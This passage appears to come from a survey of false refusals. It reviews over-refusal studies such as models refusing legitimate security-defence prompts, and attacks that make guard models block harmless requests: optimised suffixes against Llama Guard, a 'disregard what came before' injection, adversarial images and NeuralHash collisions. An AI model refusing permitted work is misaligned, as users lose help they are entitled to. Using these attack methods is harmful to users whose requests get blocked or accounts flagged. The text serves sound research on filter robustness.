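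A filter can also react to material that a user only wants analysed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals, used Claude Opus 4.8 to label 100 questions and the replies that models had given. Claude did not have to answer the questions. For five of them, Anthropic's service returned no usable output, which the study attributes to the provider's content controls. In four of those five cases, the model that was asked the question had declined to help, so the questions were probably on sensitive subjects.

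### Defensive refusal bias

Security work regularly creates this problem because defenders have to discuss the same techniques as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They examined replies from three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched the replies for typical refusal phrases and also counted evasive or watered-down answers.

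By this measure the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing any of 11 words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues sorted real prompts by vocabulary and did not pair them by meaning, so some of the difference may come from harder or riskier tasks, even though they call the two groups semantically equivalent.

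More surprisingly, models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that showed some sign of authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because people trying to get round the rules often make them. Some distrust is reasonable, since anyone can claim to have permission. But the claim should count against a user only if dishonest users make it more often than honest ones, and everyone in this competition was honest.

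Alternatively, students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something risky. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite the refused prompts without the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The drop is evidence that these signs cause some refusals, but it isn't conclusive. They don't report resubmitting the original prompts unchanged, which might also have produced some answers. In the one example they print, the rewrite also changed the stated purpose from training others to improving the writer's own skills. Their list of signs also includes phrases like "our network", which hardly claim permission.

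The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for prompts that combined a sign of authorisation with one of the 11 words, but this group was too small to support a conclusion. The published percentages imply that it contained only about ten prompts, five of which were refused. The overall rate of 12.2% is possible only if about 120 prompts contained one of the words, and the 30.5% rate for those prompts is possible only if about ten of them also mentioned authorisation.

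The program that counted refusals also overcounted them. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. The sample can't have been typical, because the program flagged only 12.2% of the full set. One of its search phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily occur in a helpful answer about securing a computer. This may have inflated the refusal rates for system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), the two highest of any task. Röttger and colleagues had the same problem when their phrase search classed a sympathetic answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry".

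Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict refusals from the prompts. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a refused prompt a higher predicted risk than an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that used only the presence of the 11 words and the signs of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a whole text, scored 0.827. They conclude that models refuse what is close in meaning to harmful content and don't simply match keywords. That is plausible, but an embedding also carries information about thousands of other words, so the comparison can't show whether models respond to meaning or to a much longer list of words.

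### A direction that produces refusals

Some researchers have looked for the cause of refusals inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

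r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They calculated this at many places in the model and used further examples to choose the version of r that controlled refusal best. Then they gave the model a harmless instruction and, at the layer where they had found r, added it to the activations x of every token:

x′ = x + r.

They did this with 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 harmless instructions. The models normally answered these instructions but refused them when r was added. With r added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers had caused this refusal, and the model produced a reason to fit it, so the explanation a model gives for refusing may be a poor guide to the cause.

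Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. Models usually refuse harmful instructions, so Arditi and colleagues' subtraction could have mixed harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction group by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens that follow group by whether the model will refuse. Adding the direction for harmfulness can also cause refusals. A false positive could therefore occur because a model misjudges a request as harmful or because it refuses a request that it internally represents as harmless. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal.

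Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, such as declining requests that are harmful, vague or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Arditi and colleagues were therefore probably wrong that refusal has only one direction, but right that adding a single direction can make a model refuse almost anything.

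### From natural errors to attacks

It is tempting to conclude that any filter with errors like these is open to attack. For the invented filter with a weight for each word, the conclusion holds. If s(m) is the score of a request m, attaching a text a gives

s(m ⊕ a) = s(m) + s(a),

so the attacker only needs a text that scores more than 1 − s(m). Suppose a question about a pharmacy's opening hours scores −1. Adding the single word "kill" brings it to 2.0, and the filter blocks it. The word adds the same 3.0 to any request, whatever the request is about.

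A contextual model doesn't add up scores this way. The filter blocks the programmer's question because "kill" is its main verb, but adding the same word to a question about opening hours may have no effect. Natural errors show that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, but they involve requests written entirely by the user. An attacker has to move other people's requests across that boundary while controlling only part of the text, and the policy must still permit the resulting requests.

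The experiments give mixed evidence on how often an attacker could get someone else's harmless request blocked by adding text to it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* comes close to testing a real attack, because it produced false refusals by inserting one token into otherwise harmless prompts. Tasawong and colleagues' word lists are less like an attack because they weren't added to anyone's request. Arditi and colleagues changed the model's activations directly, which an attacker who can only supply text can't do, and they didn't show that any harmless text has the same effect. In *Safety Reconstructed*, even three suspicious words in a prompt rarely caused false positives in most of the guards, so simply adding such words to other people's requests probably wouldn't work often.

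Access matters as well, since a student who writes "payload" in her own prompt causes only her own refusal.

A low error rate on ordinary text isn't very reassuring either. LLaDA-Guard made no mistakes on 339 prompts, which suggests an error rate below about 0.9% on similar prompts, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. But a test made of ordinary sentences probably wouldn't contain anything like the texts that Zhang and colleagues found by deliberate search.

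## Short texts optimised to trip a guard model

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, wrote a program that finds such texts by starting with an openly harmful sentence and changing it a little at a time. The sentence gets shorter and loses its meaning, but the guard model still classifies a harmless request as unsafe when the text is attached. The first version of the attack needed the guard's weights. In April 2025 Zhang and colleagues published a revision that added a search using only queries and an attack on fine-tuning data.

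### What the program looks for

The program gives every candidate text a number, called the loss, and looks for the text with the lowest one. Let P(m ⊕ a) be the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" to the permitted request m with the text a attached. In slightly simplified form, the loss is

L(a) = average over m of [−ln P(m ⊕ a)] + w₁ · length(a)² + w₂ · similarity(a, a₀),

where length is in characters and a₀ is the harmful sentence that the search started from. The first term is close to zero if the guard is almost certain to block every request, and it grows as blocks become less likely. The other two terms penalise long texts and texts that are still close in meaning to the original sentence.

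The first term uses the guard's probability because the verdict alone gives the search little information. If a change raises P for one request from 2% to 20%, the guard still passes that request, but −ln P falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, so the change counts as an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand, at w₁ = 0.0001 for length and w₂ = 0.1 for similarity. Cutting a text from 75 characters to 30 then lowers the length penalty by 0.0001 × (75² − 30²) ≈ 0.47. This is enough to reduce the total loss even if the typical probability of a block falls from nearly 100% to about 63%. The similarity score has a maximum of about 1, so the similarity penalty can hardly exceed 0.1. The length penalty therefore has more effect on a long text, which probably loses its harmful meaning mainly because so many of its words are removed.

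In each round of the search, the program first makes a few dozen altered copies of the current text by replacing or deleting tokens. It chooses replacements with GCG, a jailbreak method that uses the model's gradients to estimate which new tokens would make the wanted verdict more likely. It chooses deletions using the guard's attention values. Zhang and colleagues say it is more likely to delete tokens that contribute little to the verdict, but their printed formula makes important tokens the most likely to be deleted, which is presumably a mistake. The program then discards any copy that makes the guard block 60% or less of a small set of test requests, and keeps the remaining copy with the lowest loss. After 50 rounds, it returns the best text it has found.

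Zhang and colleagues print one full run against Llama Guard 3, starting from an instruction to build a bomb and set it off in a crowd. By the 43rd round, the text has been reduced to six words and word fragments, which form no request. One is the name of a sexual crime, which wasn't in the original sentence. The printed example combines these six with a logic puzzle about assigning seven employees to departments. Llama Guard 3 classified the result as unsafe, in the category of child exploitation, although neither the puzzle nor the added text mentions children.

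Zhang and colleagues plotted the share of blocked requests in each round for a similar setting, and it stayed high throughout. The search thus starts with a plain demand for violence, which the written policy forbids, and ends with text that the policy permits but the guard still blocks.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests why a model might react to a harmful sentence even after the harmful words are removed. It strips the openly harmful words from harmful training examples and calls the remaining wording a "refusal trigger". Harmless requests that models rejected had internal activations closer to those of these triggers than harmless requests that they accepted. The study is about over-refusal in chat models, so it doesn't establish that guard models work the same way. Refusal triggers also can't fully explain the printed run, where the search added an alarming word as well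 as removing others.

### Results with the guard's weights

Zhang and colleagues took safe requests from Alpaca (short general questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and AGIEval (exam questions in mathematics, logic and reading comprehension). They used 80% of the requests to build the attack texts and kept 20% for testing. Each search used 12 safe requests and started from one of 100 fairly short harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. They repeated every setting 20 times and averaged the results.

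The table shows the percentage of safe test requests that each model blocked when a single text had to work on every kind of task. The last column gives the average length in characters of the texts used against Llama Guard 3. Vicuna is a chatbot with its own safety training, not a separate guard.

| Allowed in the text | Position | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Vicuna 1.5 | Length |
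|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | End | 96.3 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 40 |
| Any tokens | Start | 68.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 34 |
| Any tokens | Random | 53.5 | 79.6 | 83.5 | 94.3 | 37 |
| English words | End | 93.1 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 30 |
| English words, none from a list of toxic ones | End | 81.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 49 |
| English words, none from a list of toxic ones | Random | 39.3 | 64.8 | 81.8 | 88.5 | 57 |

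The attack made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of the test requests by adding about 30 characters of English words to the end of each. These added texts excluded special characters but could include toxic words. When Zhang and colleagues also banned a list of toxic words, the texts grew to about 49 characters and worked just as well. The ban had more effect on the attack against the first Llama Guard, reducing the share of requests blocked from 93.1% to 81.3%.

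The attack works best at the end of the request and worst at a random position. One likely reason is that text at the end of the user's message is close to where Llama Guard has to answer. Its prompt contains the list of forbidden categories, then the conversation, then the instruction to give a verdict. A random position also makes the search harder, because one text has to work in many places.

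Newer versions of Llama Guard did worse. Averaged over the six settings in the table, the first version blocked 72% of the safe requests, the second 88% and the third 92%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the developers paid too little attention to false positives. That may be true, but the gap comes largely from texts placed at the start or in the middle. A guard should detect a harmful sentence anywhere in a long message, and a version that does this better will probably also flag harmful-looking fragments anywhere. The table doesn't report how many harmful requests each version caught, so it's unclear whether the extra false positives came with better detection.

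The new parts of the search have little effect on the success rates. Zhang and colleagues compared their program with plain GCG and found that their additions mainly made the texts shorter and less obviously harmful. Against Llama Guard 3, the average length fell from 179 characters to 40.

The averages understate the danger in one respect, because an attacker can run the search 20 times and use only the best result. They may also overstate it, because the test requests came from the same three collections as those used in the search, and many are exam questions or programming exercises. A text that blocks nearly all of these might block fewer of the letters, medical questions and half-finished sentences that people send to real assistants.

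The figures for Vicuna need more caution because it is a chatbot, so the search aims for a reply beginning "I'm sorry" instead of a guard's unambiguous "unsafe". A chatbot may also apologise because it can't make sense of a message that ends in gibberish. That reply still leaves the user without an answer, but it isn't a mistake by a safety filter.

### Why short requests are easier to block

Zhang and colleagues tested requests of about 100 to 3,000 characters and found that the attack succeeded more often on short ones in all their settings. A 30-character text makes up 23% of the combined input when added to a 100-character request, but only 1% when added to a 3,000-character request.

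A toy calculation shows why this could matter to a guard model. Such models combine information from different tokens by attention, which gives the tokens weights that add up to 1. At roughly four characters per token, the attacker's text takes up 8 tokens, the short question 25 and the long one 750. Suppose each of the attacker's tokens draws seven times as much attention as an ordinary one. With the short question, the attacker's share of the total is

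(8 × 7) / (8 × 7 + 25) ≈ 69%,

and with the long one it is

(8 × 7) / (8 × 7 + 750) ≈ 7%.

Real guard models have many layers and can learn to concentrate on a few tokens in a long text, so the dilution is probably much weaker than this.

Length may not be the only cause, because it varied with the type of task. The general questions usually had fewer than 300 characters, while the logic and programming questions often had more than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues think length explains the differences between tasks, but long logic puzzles might also be harder to block because they look unlike anything harmful. Padding the same question to different lengths would separate the two explanations.

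*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) comes close to that test, though without an attacker's text. It compared guards' verdicts on the same queries with and without harmless Wikipedia documents around them. With the documents added, about two-thirds of the changed verdicts on safe queries went from a wrong block to a correct pass, while 72% of those on unsafe queries went from a correct block to a wrong pass. Harmless text therefore seems to push guards towards "safe", whether or not that is correct. This supports the dilution account and suggests that a one-line question like the pharmacist's about paracetamol is more exposed than a long document. But it also means that the extra text that protects a long request from wrong blocks makes guards miss more harm.

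### Attacks without the weights

Many guards are private, so Zhang and colleagues also built a search that needs only the target's replies. It replaces, deletes and swaps whole words at random, because an outsider can't see the target's tokens, gradients or attention. It also has to measure progress by the share of test requests blocked instead of by the guard's probabilities. With 20 test requests, that share moves in steps of five percentage points, so a change that brings all 20 close to being blocked without blocking any scores the same as a change that has no effect.

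This search works largely by trial and error, without access to the model's weights. With the text at the end of the request, it made Llama Guard 3 block 85.1% of safe requests, compared with 52.7% for GPT-3.5 and 15.5% for GPT-4o. The Llama Guard 3 result is only about 14 percentage points below the best in the table, which used the weights.

However, a provider could easily notice the search. Each round tries 30 altered texts on 20 requests, so 50 rounds would take 30,000 queries, many of which would contain pieces of a harmful prompt and end in a refusal. If the provider uses an openly published guard, the attacker can avoid this problem by running the search on a private copy.

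The other way to attack a private model is to build the text on an open one and hope it works on both. Zhang and colleagues took texts optimised on Llama Guard 3 and tried them on other models. Llama Guard 2 blocked 65.8% of the requests, Vicuna 54.8% and the first Llama Guard 27.8%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, refused only 0.7%.

They attribute the good result on Llama Guard 2 to its similarity to the source model, since both descend from Llama 3. But ancestry doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. Vicuna 1.5 and the first Llama Guard both descend from Llama 2, yet the texts worked twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama Guard. A simpler explanation is that Vicuna is generally easier to attack, as it was when the attacker had access to its weights, and that the first Llama Guard is harder.

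Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 0.7% to 44.4% by preceding the optimised text with a short instruction to disregard what came before. If the model follows that instruction, it drops the user's question and replies to a meaningless fragment containing alarming words, which it could reasonably decline or apologise for. The rise is therefore due at least as much to prompt injection as to the optimised text. A test with the instruction alone would have shown how much the text added, but the first version of the paper doesn't report one.

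### Whether reasoning protects a model

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with reasoning ability resist the attack, and they base this on GPT-4o and a Gemini model whose version they don't give. This is plausible, because a model that works through a request before deciding could notice that the last few words are nonsense and judge the rest on its merits.

The drop from 52.7% to 15.5% is good evidence that one newer model, GPT-4o, was harder to attack with this search, but very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. A reasoning model, in the usual sense, is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and GPT-4o isn't. OpenAI released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the experiments don't include it or its successors. GPT-4o also differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training data and safety training. OpenAI had been reducing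 over-refusal during this period, as Cui and colleagues' comparison of two GPT-3.5 versions showed, and a model that refuses less in general should be harder to push into refusing.

A proper test of whether reasoning prevents wrong verdicts would involve attacking the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. Even if reasoning did prevent them, it would expose the model to the delays that Zhou and colleagues caused. Their texts transferred from one open model to eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

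### What the attacker needs first

The main objection to this attack is that the attacker must already control part of the victim's request. Someone who can change the victim's software files can often do more harm by stealing data or altering the answers than by causing refusals.

Zhang and colleagues reply with several ways an attacker could gain access. One is a flaw in Vanna, a tool for querying databases with a language model, that could give an outsider full control of the system. This example rather supports the objection, because an attacker with full control has little need for an optimised text. They also mention AnythingLLM, a framework for building applications on language models, which had 46 recorded vulnerabilities, mostly involving improper access to files. Such a flaw fits the attack better if it lets an outsider overwrite a template but not run code.

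To demonstrate the attack, the researchers used AnythingLLM to build an assistant for mathematics problems, with Llama Guard 3 checking the requests. Almost every request failed once the attack text was in the template. They say that attackers could exploit the recorded flaws, but they don't describe a break-in, so the demonstration covers only what happens after the text is in place.

The reply is more convincing where the attacker can supply text and nothing else. The doctored template is one such case, since many people copy templates from articles and forums. An agent might also have a component that appends a file's contents to each prompt, so anyone who can edit the file can add the attacker's text. The attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's computer in either case. The random-position results are the most relevant to the file, since the attacker may not know where in the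 prompt its contents will appear. A long file would also dilute the attacker's text.

Even an attacker with this kind of access may not need the search, because pasting in the original harmful sentence would also block nearly every request. The search makes the attack easier to hide. Few people would adopt a template that contained bomb-making instructions, but they might overlook 30 strange characters in a long one.

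It is unclear how well this works on real people. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their stealth measures make detection less likely. A string of unrelated words and fragments looks strange to any reader, and the remnant in the printed run contains a word that most readers would notice at once. The texts without toxic words are less conspicuous but longer.

### Later work on text attacks

No other team appears to have published a replication of these attacks, or a new text attack designed to make a guard model block permitted requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the method but doesn't test it. Promptfoo's *Safeguard is a Double-edged Sword*, an entry in a vulnerability database, states that the findings have not been independently verified, though this may be standard wording. In 2026 Shi and colleagues still called the deliberate triggering of false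 positives "unexplored", which overlooks the text attack but suggests how little attention it had received. The figures for Llama Guard therefore come from one team and cover only guards that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. They may not hold for Llama Guard 4 or for other companies' guards.

The closest later attack targets chatbots. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for a single text that would spoil a model's answers to any request, without deciding in advance how the answers should go wrong. For each request m, they recorded the token ŷ with which the model was most likely to begin its answer. They then scored a text a by how much less likely it made that token:

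r(a; m) = ln p(ŷ | m) − ln p(ŷ | m ⊕ a).

A second, smaller model proposed texts of up to 32 tokens and learned from the scores. Wu and colleagues picked one text for each of four open chat models and attached it, unchanged, to questions from nine standard tests. The average score fell by 40.2 percentage points, with drops in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and test. As with Llama Guard, the text worked best at the end of the request. Texts optimised for the start or for a random position lowered the average score by 25.1 and 27.3 points, respectively.

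These drops include answers that failed because the model refused, reasoned badly or used the wrong format, so they aren't refusal rates. A given text usually made a model fail in the same way each time, but the typical failure differed between models. The experiment does show that one fixed text that works on many unrelated requests, the main ingredient of Zhang and colleagues' attack, can be produced without their program and can affect models other than Llama Guard.

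Spoiling a chatbot's answer probably takes more text than flipping a guard's verdict, because a chatbot can recover from a bad first word, while a guard's first word is usually its whole verdict. When Wu and colleagues allowed only 16 tokens, the damage fell by about half, to 20.9 points. The 30-character texts used against Llama Guard 3 are only about 8 tokens long. For a guard that answers either "safe" or "unsafe", making "safe" less likely is nearly the same as making "unsafe" more likely, so the score r would closely match the first term of Zhang and colleagues' loss. That gives some reason to expect the newer method to work on guards too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any.

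## Altered images that filters read as unsafe

An attacker who alters images may not need access to anyone's software, because people often download photographs from strangers and upload them elsewhere. But the attacker has to alter each image before knowing what anyone will ask about it.

### How small changes to pixels add up

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe the usual design of a model that accepts images. A vision encoder converts the picture into numbers, called an embedding. A second component converts the embedding into tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's question.

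Pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, but pictures that look different can too. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that such pairs are easy to make by adjusting the pixels of one picture until the network represents it in nearly the same way as an unrelated picture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a version by Sabour and colleagues that limits how much any pixel value can change, so the adjusted picture still looks like the original to a person.

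Small changes are enough because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, each between 0 and 255. Take an invented encoder in which changing any value by one level moves some number in the embedding by w, up or down. If someone changes every value by 8 levels at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the number typically moves by about

8w × √270,000 ≈ 4,200w.

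An attacker who has the encoder's weights can work out the right direction for each value. All the effects then add up to

8w × 270,000 = 2,160,000w,

which is about 520 times as much, although a person would see a similar faint grain in both cases. Real encoders aren't this simple, so attack programs take many small steps and recalculate the directions after each one.

### Guessing what users will ask

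Shao and colleagues imagined an AI company that publishes pictures which its rivals' chatbots refuse to discuss but its own chatbot handles normally. Their program, MLLM-Refusal, starts with a list of "shadow questions", which are guesses at what users might ask. It then looks for the small change δ to a picture I that maximises

average over models M and questions q of P_M(R | I + δ, q),

where R is a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help. No pixel value may move by more than 8 levels. With the altered pictures, the open chat model LLaVA-1.5 refused over 88% of the harmless prompts from one standard test, while models that the program hadn't targeted refused almost none.

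Shi and colleagues used this method against guard models by replacing the stock refusal with the verdict "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for images and text, then blocked 96.5% of requests that used the guessed prompts. The rate fell to 68.7% when simulated users wrote their own requests. The program had partly fitted the pictures to the guessed prompts, which cannot cover everything that users type.

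### Matching one unsafe picture or many

An attacker can rely less on guessing users' prompts if he targets the picture's embedding instead of the filter's verdict. He picks a picture that the policy forbids, such as a violent scene, and alters a harmless picture until the encoder gives both similar embeddings. The encoder processes only the picture, so the embedding stays the same whatever the user types. The attack also relies on the fact that filters tend to reject a whole request if the picture alone is bad enough.

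However, an embedding also reflects the colours, textures and layout of the chosen picture, which have nothing to do with why the policy forbids the picture. The program may use up its small allowance of pixel changes imitating these details.

Shi and colleagues' own method, Unsafe Semantic Distillation (USD), matches many unsafe pictures at once. Let sⱼ be the cosine similarity between the altered picture's embedding and that of the jth of N unsafe pictures. USD tries to minimise

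D = −ln[ (1/N) · Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ) ],

where τ is a setting called the temperature. Each unsafe picture pulls the altered one towards itself with a strength proportional to exp(sⱼ / τ), so the closest ones pull hardest. If three unsafe pictures have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and τ is 0.1, their shares of the pull are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising τ to 0.5 makes the shares more equal, at 40%, 33% and 27%.

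At each of the 2,000 steps, the program draws a new random batch of unsafe pictures. A change that imitates one picture's background helps only when that picture is in the batch, while a change that produces a feature common to many unsafe pictures helps nearly every time. The process therefore favours common features. The guard has probably learned to treat these as unsafe alongside many different prompts, so the attack should still work when the user types something unexpected.

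USD also keeps the prompt-guessing objective as a check that the new embedding really changes the verdict. With one guessed prompt T drawn at each step, the full loss is

L = −ln P(unsafe | I + δ, T) + λ · D,

where λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, USD's success rate rose from 38% with one unsafe picture to 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. Adding guessed prompts beyond the first ten had almost no effect. The guard also blocked 75% to 78% of USD's altered pictures when they came with no text, compared with 50% to 57% of those made by methods that match a single picture.

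The 38% success rate is surprisingly low, since guessing prompts without matching any picture worked about two-thirds of the time. The loss term for matching one picture may have interfered with the other term.

### Results on four guard models

Shi and colleagues took 100 everyday photographs from each of two public question-answering tests, TextVQA and VQAv2, and kept only those that Llama Guard 3 Vision accepted. To simulate users, they had GPT-4o mini write ten requests for each photograph, none of which the attack programs used. For a picture of a small teal van, these included requests to name the shade of paint, make the van red, and write about an artist who travels in it.

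The table shows the percentage of simulated requests that each guard blocked for the TextVQA photographs when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels. MF-ii-tt and Chain of Attack are existing methods that match an unsafe picture.

| Guard model | MLLM-Refusal (guessed prompts) | MF-ii-tt | Chain of Attack | USD (many unsafe pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 68.7 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 82.8 |
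| LLaVA-Guard 1.2 | 62.3 | 52.7 | 57.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen-Guard 1.2 | 64.8 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 85.9 |
| ShieldVLM | 62.3 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 75.6 |

USD beat guessing prompts, the best of the older methods, by 13 to 21 percentage points. Its success rates on the VQAv2 photographs were similar, at 77.2% to 84.3%. With a limit of 8 levels, its success rates across both sets ranged from 70.4% to 80.6%. Shi and colleagues summarise their results as 78–84%, which matches the range for Llama Guard 3 Vision alone.

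ShieldVLM was the hardest to attack, but it still blocked about three-quarters of the harmless requests. Its developers trained it to reason about the picture and the text before giving a verdict, so reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this kind of false positive. The experiment can't show whether reasoning helped a little, because the guards also differ in other ways.

The percentages probably count pairs of a picture and a request, because they include decimals and each set had only 100 photographs. A rate of 83% would then mean that 83% of the pairs were blocked, not that 83% of the pictures blocked every request, as the formal definition of the attack requires. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a picture that blocks eight out of ten requests is still nearly useless to the person who downloaded it.

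Before the attack, the guards blocked at most 0.4% of the same requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that this rate is low because Shi and colleagues, when preparing the test, removed photographs that the guard rejected and replaced any request that it blocked when paired with the unaltered picture. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the attack, but it makes the 0.4% weak evidence of how often these guards make mistakes in ordinary use.

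People may notice the changes, although Shi and colleagues call them imperceptible. Their evidence is sample pictures and a measure called LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. An LPIPS score of 0 means no difference, and the altered pictures scored 0.21 with a limit of 8 levels and 0.31 with 16. Shi and colleagues consider both scores low but report no test with human viewers. A change of 16 levels can show up as grain in smooth areas such as a clear sky, so the results for 8 levels are a better guide to what a well-hidden attack could achieve.

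### Choosing the accusation

An attacker can also choose which rule the picture appears to break. Shi and colleagues steered the guards towards one risk category by using unsafe pictures from only that category. Llama Guard 3 Vision assigned the altered pictures to the target category in 80.6% of cases for violent crimes and 79.8% for sex-related crimes. For LLaVA-Guard, the figures were 76.7% for its violence category and 77.3% for its sexual content category.

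This could harm the user more than an ordinary refusal, because a service might suspend the account for a suspected sex crime when the user had only uploaded a picture of a landscape.

### The attacker needs the guard's weights

All these results assume a white-box attacker, because the program uses the guard's weights at every step to calculate how each pixel affects the embedding and the verdict. Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard 3 Vision, but the attacker also has to know that the target uses that guard.

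If the attacker guesses wrong about which guard a service uses, the attack almost always fails. When Shi and colleagues tried pictures made for one guard on the other three, the success rates were between 0.7% and 3.7%, which they attribute to differences between the vision encoders. They also describe this as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service, because the pictures won't trigger his own guard. But it means that a service with a private guard is at little risk from this version of the attack. The optimised texts transferred much better, at least from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 2.

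An attacker might get round this by optimising one picture against several open guards at once. Shao and colleagues' formula averages over several models, but Shi and colleagues don't report trying this with USD. An operator who fine-tunes an open guard without changing its vision encoder might also remain vulnerable.

Ordinary image processing helped only a little. With a limit of 8 levels, JPEG compression reduced USD's success against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, Gaussian blur to 67.0% and average smoothing to 61.4%. These figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker who knows which processing a service applies could include it in the optimisation.

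Stronger processing can also make a model less accurate. In Shao and colleagues' tests on chat models, adding random noise reduced refusals but lowered accuracy from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning the pictures with an image-generating model lowered it to 78%.

### Pictures with a forbidden fingerprint

Some filters only compare a picture's fingerprint with a list, without judging what the picture shows. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if someone resizes the picture, so services that search for known images of child sexual abuse often use perceptual hashes, which are designed to change little or not at all. According to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), over 70 companies use Microsoft's perceptual hash, PhotoDNA.

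This tolerance makes false matches easier to produce than with exact fingerprints. An attacker who has a perceptual hash from the list can change a harmless picture until its hash is the same, without having the forbidden file. Researchers call two different pictures with the same hash a collision.

The best-known example is NeuralHash, which Apple announced in August 2021 it would use to look for known abuse images among photos uploaded to iCloud. Later that month, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash from code in iOS 14.3 (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Within hours, someone claimed to have produced two clearly different pictures with the same hash, according to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. OSNews names him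 as Cory Cornelius.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then tested this on a large scale with a copy of NeuralHash that they had extracted from a Mac. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers, which it combines into 96 new ones, y₁ to y₉₆. Each bit of the hash is 1 if the corresponding yᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. To produce a chosen hash, the attacker has to give every yᵢ the right sign. If tᵢ is +1 for a wanted 1 and −1 for a wanted 0, the loss is

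(1/96) · Σᵢ max(0, −tᵢ · yᵢ),

which penalises only the bits that are still wrong. A second term rewards the program for keeping the picture similar to the original.

The hashes of 20,580 dog pictures stood in for the list of forbidden images. The program chose the closest of these hashes for each of 10,000 ordinary photographs and tried to alter the photograph to match it. This produced a collision for 90.81% of the photographs, after 1,190 steps on average. Most of the altered photographs had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

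A long list helps the attacker, who can pick the easiest target. If hashes were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 48 of the 96 bits, but the closest of 20,580 hashes would differ in only about 29. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) mentions attacks on PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, that are similar to those on NeuralHash.

### What a collision would have triggered

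A single colliding picture would have had no visible effect on an iCloud user. Apple (2021) explains in a security review of its plan that the phone would compare each photo with an encrypted list during upload. Neither the phone nor Apple's servers could see the result until the account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. The servers could then decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos and check them with a second perceptual hash. Human reviewers would look at any that still matched. If they confirmed the finding, Apple would disable the account and report its owner to a child safety organisation.

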